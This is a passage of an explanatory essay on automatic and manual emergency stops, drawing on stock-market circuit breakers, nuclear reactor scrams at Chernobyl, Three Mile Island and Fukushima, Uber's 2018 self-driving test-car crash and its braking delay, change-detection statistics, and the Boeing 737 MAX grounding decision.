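The distance between thresholds is probably the most important difference between the Chinese and American breakers. After China's first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the market for the day. In the United States, the index must fall 6 points beyond the first threshold to trigger a second halt and 13 points beyond it to close the market, so a seller who waits through the first halt is unlikely to be left unable to sell. The first threshold also needs to be high enough to avoid false alarms. By the Working Group's count, the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent or more within a day only 16 times since 1962.

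The first halt on American exchanges lasted an hour in 1988 and 30 minutes from 1996. From 1998 it was an hour again for falls before 2 p.m., and since 2012 it has been 15 minutes. A suitable length depends on what people need to do during the halt. Five seconds was enough to bring buyers back to a nearly empty market in 2010, but an official advisory committee thought it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Brokers need longer if they have to reach clients or collect more cash from them. Even a long halt deals only with a single day, and large crashes tend to build over several, as the physicist Didier Sornette points out in *Critical Market Crashes*. He notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses.

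The March 2020 halts also led to a change in how trading restarts. CME now reopens its stock-index futures after ten minutes, five minutes before shares can trade, so that investors have a recent price to guide them when the share auctions begin. Overnight, by contrast, if S&P futures fall 7 per cent, trading stops until someone is willing to buy at that price, according to NBC Miami.

Nobody has to approve the American share halt, but in 2020 halting futures at CME still depended on people. CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff listened in on a conference call and stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the gap. Futures exchanges may also order their own halts, and the rules generally set no limit on how long these last, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). This power to add halts threatens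 a commitment to stop much less than a power to cancel them would.

China's regulator cancelled its circuit breaker within hours of the second closure. The triggers were so bad that this was probably the right decision, but traders will have less reason to believe in the next one. The same is true of promises made by any body that can release itself from them, as the AI company Anthropic did in 2026 with its promise to pause development. American exchanges have also revised their circuit breaker several times, but they did so months or years after the crisis and needed the SEC's approval. They ran the current version as a pilot for almost ten years, until the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made it permanent.

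## Nuclear reactors, where a stop can do harm and operators are given time to wait

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and its fuel melts if nothing carries that heat away. Its designers therefore have to plan for the hours and days after a shutdown as well as the shutdown itself, whereas an exchange can halt trading for fifteen minutes and do nothing more until trading resumes. Designers also try to ensure that operators don't need to do anything during the first half hour of an emergency.

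### The scram and the heat it leaves behind

A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which uranium nuclei split and release heat and neutrons, and some of those neutrons split more nuclei. Engineers call the balance of this process reactivity. Power rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. An emergency shutdown, or scram, makes reactivity strongly negative by inserting rods of a neutron-absorbing material, such as boron, into the core.

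Pressurised-water reactors are the most common type, and in most of them electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods into the core within a few seconds, so a power failure also shuts the reactor down. This makes the scram fail-safe, unlike the locomotive brakes at Lac-Mégantic. It is also a pre-committed stop. Sensors trigger it when power, pressure or coolant flow crosses a set limit, because a reactor's power can multiply faster than operators can read the instruments. Operators can also trigger it with a button.

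The scram ends the chain reaction, but the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, so the reactor is safe only while something keeps cooling it. The decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown, a little over 1 per cent after an hour and about half a per cent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour.

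### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the emergency shutdown (scram) itself added reactivity. In 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) emphasized the Soviet account, which blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It reprints a Soviet commission's 1991 report, which reconstructed the events from the plant's recorders and later calculations.

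In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could briefly power cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had unexpectedly dropped to 30 megawatts, and they had managed to raise it only to 200. The test plan called for 700, and full power was about 3,200. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and the operators had pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate. The equivalent of only eight rods remained in the core, although the rules required at least 15. The operators probably did not know this figure, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

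One weakness of this type of reactor, the RBMK, was its cooling water. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so more boiling increased the power, which caused more boiling. In normal operation, the fuel's loss of reactivity as it heated up outweighed this effect. But below about 20 per cent of full power, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the steam effect dominated and left the reactor prone to sudden surges. At 200 megawatts, the Chernobyl reactor was running at about 6 per cent of full power.

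The other weakness was in the rods. Most of them had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel while the rod was up. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, and the control rods started down at about 0.4 metres per second. The absorbers entering the top of the core weakened the reaction there, but at the bottom the graphite displacers pushed out water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there grew stronger. Clearing the 1.25 metres of water at that speed takes about three seconds. The xenon concentrated in the middle of the core had left the upper and lower halves running almost as two separate reactors, so the absorbers at the top did little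 to slow the reaction at the bottom.

At 01:23:43, alarms showed power above 530 megawatts and rising fast. According to the Soviet commission's reconstruction, fuel in the lower core overheated and broke up, and its contact with the water produced a burst of steam that further increased reactivity. Six seconds after the first alarms, instruments registered a pressure rise that indicated a burst fuel channel. The damage jammed the rods about halfway down. Estimates of peak power in Nuclear Engineering International range from 140 to 400 times full power.

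The effect of pressing the button depended on where the rods were at the time. According to calculations the commission cites, a scram with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core would have cut reactivity strongly. With 15, it would have done little for the first six seconds, and with seven, close to the actual number that night, it would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Full insertion took 18 seconds, so the scram would eventually have shut the reactor down if the reactor had survived the first half of the insertion.

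Engineers had known about the effect for more than two years, since tests in late 1983 revealed it at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told the other plants, promised to change the rods, and recommended that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211 rods. Neither the change nor the limit was adopted before the accident, apparently because many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Soviet officials told the IAEA that the plants afterwards replaced the rods with ones that left no water at the bottom, cut the insertion time to 12 seconds, and added 24 fast rods that act in less than 2.5 seconds.

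### What started the surge

It is still unclear why the operator pressed the button. The Soviet commission found no alarm or rise in power that warranted it, and the crew may just have been ending the test. The commission concluded that pressing the button initiated the accident.

The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* also gives a rival explanation. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it powered slowed too, and slightly warmer water entered the core. Boiling may then have started at the bottom and set off a power surge, which the rods then made worse. INSAG-7 calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but adds that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

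Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed the boiling theory in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that coolant flow fell by only 10 per cent in the 36 seconds before the scram, that the automatic regulator compensated, and that power did not rise. Dyatlov had gone to prison for the accident and had a strong reason to blame the rods, but the commission, which was not in his position, read the records in much the same way. The records are not conclusive, because the plant's main logging program did not store power or reactivity and took readings too slowly to follow events that lasted a few seconds. On balance, the evidence suggests that pressing the scram button triggered the surge, though the positive steam effect probably caused most of the damage once the surge was under way.

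The commission thought that from about half past midnight nobody could have scrammed the reactor without damaging the core, so it does not follow that the crew should have waited. An automatic scram would not have helped, because it used the same rods. The operators had blocked a trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped, and the IAEA's first report said that this trip would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 withdraws that claim and says the trip might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier than the scram button did.

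### Three Mile Island, and pumps that the operators turned down

The automatic systems at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania started correctly during the accident on 28 March 1979. The accident began at about four in the morning, when pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it.

| Time from the start | Event |
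|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor scrams automatically |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject cooling water |
| 4 to 5 minutes | Operators shut off one pump and throttle the flow from the other |
| 100 minutes | Operators switch off the last of the main coolant pumps, which are shaking badly |
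| 142 minutes | An operator closes a backup valve and stops the leak |

Two instruments misled the operators. A light on the panel went out when the electrical signal holding the relief valve open stopped. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was still open. The other instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling circuit. A rising level normally means there is plenty of water, but this time steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water up into the tank while the circuit drained through the open valve. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they turned the emergency water down.

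In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system held. Roughly half the core melted, but little radioactive material got out of the building. If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the pumps would have replaced the water leaking out, and the plant would probably have avoided serious damage even with the valve stuck.

Meddling was only part of the problem. The operators turned the pumps down within five minutes, which was much too soon, but they also took more than two hours to close a valve they could have closed from the control room. They made both errors because they misunderstood the plant's condition. More time would have helped them only if the pumps had kept running while they worked out what was wrong.

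Another crew had already made the first mistake in September 1977, according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, the same kind of valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated, but the President's Commission found that they disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions.

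### Thirty minutes in which nobody has to act

Regulators had begun to worry about hurried operators before Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that in 1978 the agency began considering how much time operators need for safety actions and which actions a plant should perform automatically. In some existing plants, operators had to switch the emergency cooling from one water source to another by hand after a pipe break, and a bigger break left them less time to do it.

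An American industry standard, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), requires designers to automate an action unless they can show that an operator would have enough time to perform it. The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

In Britain, reactor operators are usually given 30 minutes before they need to act. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that no human intervention should be necessary for about that long after a safety system starts. The designer's calculations must show that the plant stays safe during that time even if the operators do nothing. The guide quotes similar IAEA advice, which suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60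 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

ONR admits that the number does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need, which depends on the plant and the fault. The reasoning behind it is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The risk of error falls as they get time to think. The crew at Three Mile Island closely fits this description of operators early in a fault.

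Suppose a plant needs extra cooling running within 50 minutes of the first alarm, and starting it by hand takes 10 minutes. The analyst assumes that operators begin no earlier than minute 30, even if tests suggest they could diagnose the fault in 15 minutes. They therefore finish at minute 40, 10 minutes before the deadline. If diagnosis is likely to take 35 minutes, the analyst must use that figure, which leaves a margin of five minutes. If the plant needs the cooling within 35 minutes, the operators cannot finish in time under the rule, and the designer should automate the action or give the plant more water to begin with.

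The guide also recommends that, during those 30 minutes, operators should not be able to switch off or turn down a safety system that is responding correctly to a live signal. Such a lock would have kept the emergency pumps running at Three Mile Island. Operators may still add to the automatic response by starting a safety system early or stepping in if one fails, much as American futures exchanges may order trading halts in addition to the automatic ones.

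If the signal is wrong, the lock forces operators to let the system do something unnecessary for a while. For most reactor faults this does little harm, since an unneeded scram mainly loses the owner some electricity, but at Chernobyl it would have been disastrous. The rule assumes that the automatic action is safe in every state the reactor can get into, and designers have to demonstrate this before anyone relies on the rule.

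ONR does not insist on 30 minutes where the right action is obvious. Its guide accepts that a crane driver, for example, can respond sooner, because the driver is already at the controls, faces few possible faults and can make the load safe simply by stopping. Knight Capital's staff were more like the crane driver than a reactor crew, because they could disconnect a router without diagnosing the fault first, and no automatic stop had already acted for them. In a reactor that meets the rule, the control rods drop and the pumps start automatically, so the operators can safely wait while they work out what is wrong.

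### Three days, and then people again

Some newer reactors extend the grace period from half an hour to about three days. Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, claims that its AP1000 needs no operator action and no power from the grid or diesel generators for 72 hours after an accident. It relies on gravity, evaporation and natural circulation instead of the pumps used in older plants. Steam from the reactor condenses on the inside of a steel containment vessel and runs back down to the core. A tank above the vessel holds about three million litres of water, which flows down the outside and carries the heat away.

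The industry calls such plants "passive", which is slightly generous because valves still have to open at the start, using batteries or other stored energy. Westinghouse's evidence comes from calculations and scaled-down tests, since no real accident has tested the full three days. The fuel still gives off heat after 72 hours, so by then somebody must have brought in pumps to refill the tank.

### Fukushima and the cost of waiting

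One objection to giving operators time to wait is that it teaches them not to act, which can be fatal. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, all three running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and flooded the generators and many of the batteries. The chain reactions had stopped, but the plant had lost most of its means of removing decay heat.

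Unit 1 had a passive cooling system, a condenser that needed no pumps. The designers had made its control circuits treat a loss of power like a broken pipe, for which the safe response was to close the condenser's valves. When the circuits lost battery power, this fail-safe feature closed the valves and shut off the cooling when the reactor most needed it. Managers at the plant believed for hours that the condenser was working, and the core began to melt that evening.

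Unit 3 had much more time. Some of its batteries survived, and pumps driven by the reactor's own steam kept it cool for about a day and a half. At 02:42 on 13 March, operators switched off the last of these pumps, which was running outside its normal range, because they feared it would break. They meant to replace it with a fire pump, which works only at low pressure, but they could not open the valves to lower the reactor's pressure. Workers had to gather batteries from cars to operate the valves. Water began to flow in again at 09:25, after a gap of six hours and 43 minutes. The core melted, and the next day a hydrogen explosion wrecked the building and injured 11 people.

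The gap in cooling began when operators stopped one system before its replacement was ready, but the earlier delay also mattered. The plant's staff had about 36 hours to collect batteries and connect fire engines to Unit 3, and an investigation committee set up by the Japanese government criticised them for preparing too slowly. They were also dealing with two other failing reactors, blocked roads and an explosion at Unit 1, so it is hard to say how much faster they could have been.

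Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the authorities in Fukushima have attributed more than 2,000 deaths, mostly among elderly evacuees, to the hardships that followed the disaster. Not all of those deaths are due to the reactors, and faster work at Unit 3 would not have prevented the evacuation, which had begun on the first evening. The objection is still a good one, because a delay in cooling a reactor can help force people from their homes, and some may die as a result.

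The 30-minute rule requires designers to build plants in which waiting is safe. It is not an instruction to operators to wait when the equipment that makes waiting safe has stopped working, as it had at Fukushima. ONR's guide says that the rule does not apply to severe accidents, where operators may have to act at once. It also warns against relying on them to succeed, because they will be under great stress and will have met such conditions only in exercises.

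A grace period also helps only if people use it to prepare for its end. Grid power took more than a week to reach the first of the damaged Fukushima reactors, so even a plant with a 72-hour grace period would have needed outside help.

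## Uber's test car, 2018, and a delay built in to avoid false alarms

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before. It then held off emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to keep the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist.

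Britain's 30-minute rule for reactors also gives people time before they act, but only once automatic systems have started to make the plant safe. Uber's car, travelling at 43 mph, delayed before starting any emergency response.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path.

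| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
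| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, but it gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg walking steadily across the road.

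The system never labelled the woman crossing the road a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber had not designed it to allow for jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber had trained them to watch for it.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked.

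### One second of "action suppression"

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. The software then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

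The delay applied only when the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, and a real emergency would usually be worse a second later, so in practice the design left most real emergencies to the operator. The system did not alert her when the delay began, and its only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Removing the one-second delay would have helped only modestly unless Uber had also let the car brake more sharply. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and it hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber let the braking force build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which is much easier to survive.

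The car took 4.4 seconds after the first detection to recognise the emergency, which was longer than the built-in delay. A correct prediction in the first three seconds would probably have let it stop in time.

The NTSB accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in experimental software, which is bound to produce false alarms. But it objected that the pause and the design choice not to brake when braking could only make a crash less severe together removed protection that nothing else replaced.

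### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking or steering in time to avoid the crash.

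The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The design also depended on the operator to keep watching closely, but research the NTSB cites finds that people watch an automated system less carefully the more reliable it is. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and supervisors rarely checked the video from the camera that faced the driver. The one-second delay would have done little to help even an attentive operator, because she would have had to act on what she saw on the road well before the software registered an emergency.

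The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Fortune (2018), Uber said the braking was disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and both explanations may be true.

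Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which the system could detect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal. In the simulations, the Volvo system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. That is only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software registered the emergency, so immediate hard braking could still have saved Herzberg.

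### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. By then it had shortened the delay in stages, checking the effects, and then removed it. The car now braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe, and it could increase its braking force four times as fast. The Volvo system stayed on. The software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it allowed for people crossing mid-block.

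According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that false alarms caused no more hard braking after it removed the delay than before. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph, because it is the company's own account and comes from slow driving on a single short loop. Uber had also improved the tracking at the same time, which probably removed some of the false alarms that the delay was meant to catch.

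### When an uncertain alarm justifies a stop

Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The figures do not show how many of these followed a false alarm, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason risks being hit from behind.

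Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Waiting to find out does harm H if it is real, and stopping immediately costs C if it is false. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Stopping now is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as saying that p is greater than C / (C + H). If waiting for a second does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the break-even probability is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. H covers only the extra harm done during the wait, and it can grow as the wait goes on.

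The rule assumes that waiting will reveal whether the alarm is real. If it might not, waiting is worth less, because the operator may still have to make a needless stop afterwards. The break-even probability is then lower. Uber's delay made sense only if one more second of data would often show that an alarm was false.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 miles and always detects it, but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. Only one alarm in 101 is real, so p is about 1 per cent and, under the rule, the car should wait. If better tracking reduces the false alarms to one in 10,000 miles, one alarm in 11 is real, p rises to 9 per cent, and the car should brake at once. Improving the software can therefore remove the justification for a delay.

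C also depends on the kind of response. A needless beep does much less harm than needless hard braking, so it is worth sounding at a much lower probability of a collision. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of slowing gently. Uber's design withheld the beep along with the brakes. The rule also does not support the decision not to brake hard after the delay, when a real collision was much more likely and braking would have been worthwhile even if it only slowed the impact.

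### Page's test and the price of fewer false alarms

An alarm often depends on many weak readings, none convincing alone. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to combine them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory that grew out of it, on how to detect a change as fast as possible without too many false alarms.

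The test scores each reading by its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the reading would be if the fault had begun than if everything were normal. A reading twice as likely under the fault scores +0.69, and one half as likely scores −0.69. The test adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Scores are negative on average before the fault, which keeps the total near zero, and positive on average once it begins, which makes the total climb.

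For example, a sensor's normal readings might average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault might raise the average to 1. Each reading's score is then its value minus 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.3, 0.9 and 2.1 score −0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.6. The running total, which never drops below 0, is 0 after the first reading, then 0.8, 1.2 and 2.8.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a very small fault that begins at the 500th reading. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the fault 60 readings after it begins, but with a threshold of 1, the test raises a false alarm at the 112th reading.

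In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out the price of waiting. Much of his early work on the subject came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. He judged each test by its delay in the worst case, and showed that when false alarms are rare, hardly any test can beat Page's. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. The delay, counted in readings, is roughly

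ln(average number of readings between false alarms) / D,

where ln is the natural logarithm and D is the average score of a reading after the fault begins. D measures how different faulty readings look from normal ones, and in the example it is 0.5. If the sensor takes ten readings a second in a car travelling at 44 mph, the formula gives these results.

| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Delay | Distance travelled |
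|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 6.9 | 1.4 seconds | 27 metres |
| 17 minutes | 9.2 | 1.8 seconds | 36 metres |
| 28 hours | 13.8 | 2.8 seconds | 54 metres |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. That is quite acceptable for a slow process, but this car travels another 27 metres in the extra 1.4 seconds, which is more than the distance between Uber's car and Herzberg when its software registered the emergency.

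A clearer signal reduces the delay without adding false alarms. If the fault raised the average reading to 2 instead of 1, D would be 2, and the delay would fall from 2.8 seconds to 0.7, still with one false alarm every 28 hours. Spending on better sensors or tracking can therefore help more than any adjustment to the threshold.

Uber's software dropped an object's history whenever its label changed, even though a new label was no evidence that Herzberg had stopped walking. Page's test resets to zero only when the readings suggest that nothing is wrong. The one-second delay also applied however strong the evidence was, whereas a few very clear readings can set off the alarm in Page's test almost immediately.

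### Rare and unfamiliar faults

Calculating a score requires knowing what readings look like before and after the fault. Engineers can usually measure normal operation, but they may never have seen the fault. Suppose the test in the example is designed to detect a rise in the average to 1, but a new kind of fault raises it to only 0.4. The average score is then −0.1, so the total keeps drifting back towards zero, and an alarm will come only by chance.

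Engineers can test for a range of faults at once, which takes more computing, or design the test around the hardest fault in that range to detect. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) reports that the second method usually leads to a longer delay than a test designed with exact knowledge of the fault. Neither method helps with a fault outside the range the engineers considered. Uber's software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block, although Uber's own staff encountered such pedestrians all the time.

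The simple version of the test also treats each reading as independent of the last, but camera errors are often related. If a camera mistakes a shadow for a person in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next, and adding up the scores counts the same mistake repeatedly. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how the statistician T. L. Lai extended the theory to dependent readings in 1998. To use his extension, the engineer needs to know how each reading depends on earlier ones, which is even harder to learn for a fault that has rarely happened.

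Lorden's formula also doesn't give the probability that an alarm is real. A related test by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev calculates the probability that a fault has begun and raises the alarm when that probability passes a threshold, much like the break-even rule. But the test needs an initial estimate of how often faults occur, and there is no record from which to estimate this for a fault that has never happened.

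In that case the break-even rule can still be used in reverse. An operator who can roughly estimate C and H can calculate how likely a fault must be to justify a stop, then ask whether anyone can honestly say the fault is less likely than that. If a needless stop does a hundredth of the harm done by waiting, waiting is justified only if the chance of a real fault is below about 1 per cent.

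## The Boeing 737 MAX, kept in service for four months after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Within ten days the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered emergency action over a flaw in the model's flight-control software. In December the agency estimated that the flaw would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

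Unlike the one-second delay that engineers had programmed into Uber's software, the FAA's months-long delay was a choice by officials whose agency had a written estimate of the risk.

### One sensor and a repeated push

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to pitch its nose up when it was already high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor measured a high angle to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up.

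The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing, reprints Boeing slides showing that each push could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and took about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse a push with electric thumb switches. But using the switches also reset MCAS, so if the reading was still high, it pushed again five seconds after the pilots released the switches. Unless the pilots fully reversed every push, the pushes added up until pulling back on the control column could no longer hold the nose up.

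A repairer had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. Boeing had meant every MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. At a meeting with Boeing officials that November, an official from the American Airlines pilots' union complained that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

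### The cutout switches

Cutout switches between the pilots could stop MCAS by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor. But the pilots' thumb switches needed the same motor, so after the cutout the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it unless the pilots moved it back by turning a wheel by hand. Using the cutout switches therefore left the aircraft safe only if the pilots had first undone most of the tilt or could still turn the wheel.

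The Ethiopian crew could not move the stabiliser by hand. Air presses harder on it as an aircraft speeds up, and the early data suggested that theirs had passed 500 miles an hour. Sam Graves, a pilot and the committee's senior Republican, compared moving the stabiliser by hand at such speeds to pushing open a car door at 100 miles an hour. The crew then switched the system back on, presumably to get the electric motor back, but this also reconnected MCAS.

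Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, told the hearing that pilots with a runaway stabiliser should slow down and that "there is plenty of time". But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS push and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react in four seconds.

The right response was not obvious either. John Cox, a former 737 pilot, told the hearing that another system on recent 737s routinely moves the stabiliser by itself, so pilots might not see the movement as a fault. A false sensor reading could also make the control column shake and become harder to pull, and set off an airspeed warning.

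### From the first crash to the second

Most of the dates here come from the FAA's summary of the MAX review (2020) and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on an 18-month investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash |
| 7 November | FAA issues an emergency directive to pilots |
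| 27 November | Boeing tells the pilots' union that a fix may take about six weeks |
| 3 December | FAA engineers complete their forecast |
| 14 February 2019 | FAA's head of safety describes the crash to congressmen as a "one-off" |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines crash |
| 13 March | FAA grounds the MAX |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA lifts the grounding |

In its November directive, the FAA told crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included using the cutout switches, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA meant the directive as a temporary measure until Boeing changed the software.

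### How a forecast of 15 crashes supported continued flight

The FAA's engineers used a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They assumed that 4,800 of the aircraft would eventually be in service, over a fleet life of about 30 years. They also assumed that, with the directive in force, one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false MCAS push and would crash, killing everyone on board and a few people on the ground. They estimated just over 15 crashes and 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years, which implies roughly 1,500 false MCAS pushes over the life of the fleet.

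A review board at the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on 11 December. On its form, the board classed the fault as unsafe and called for a design change, but described the risk to the fleet as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" in the meantime. The engineers expected the fix by July 2019.

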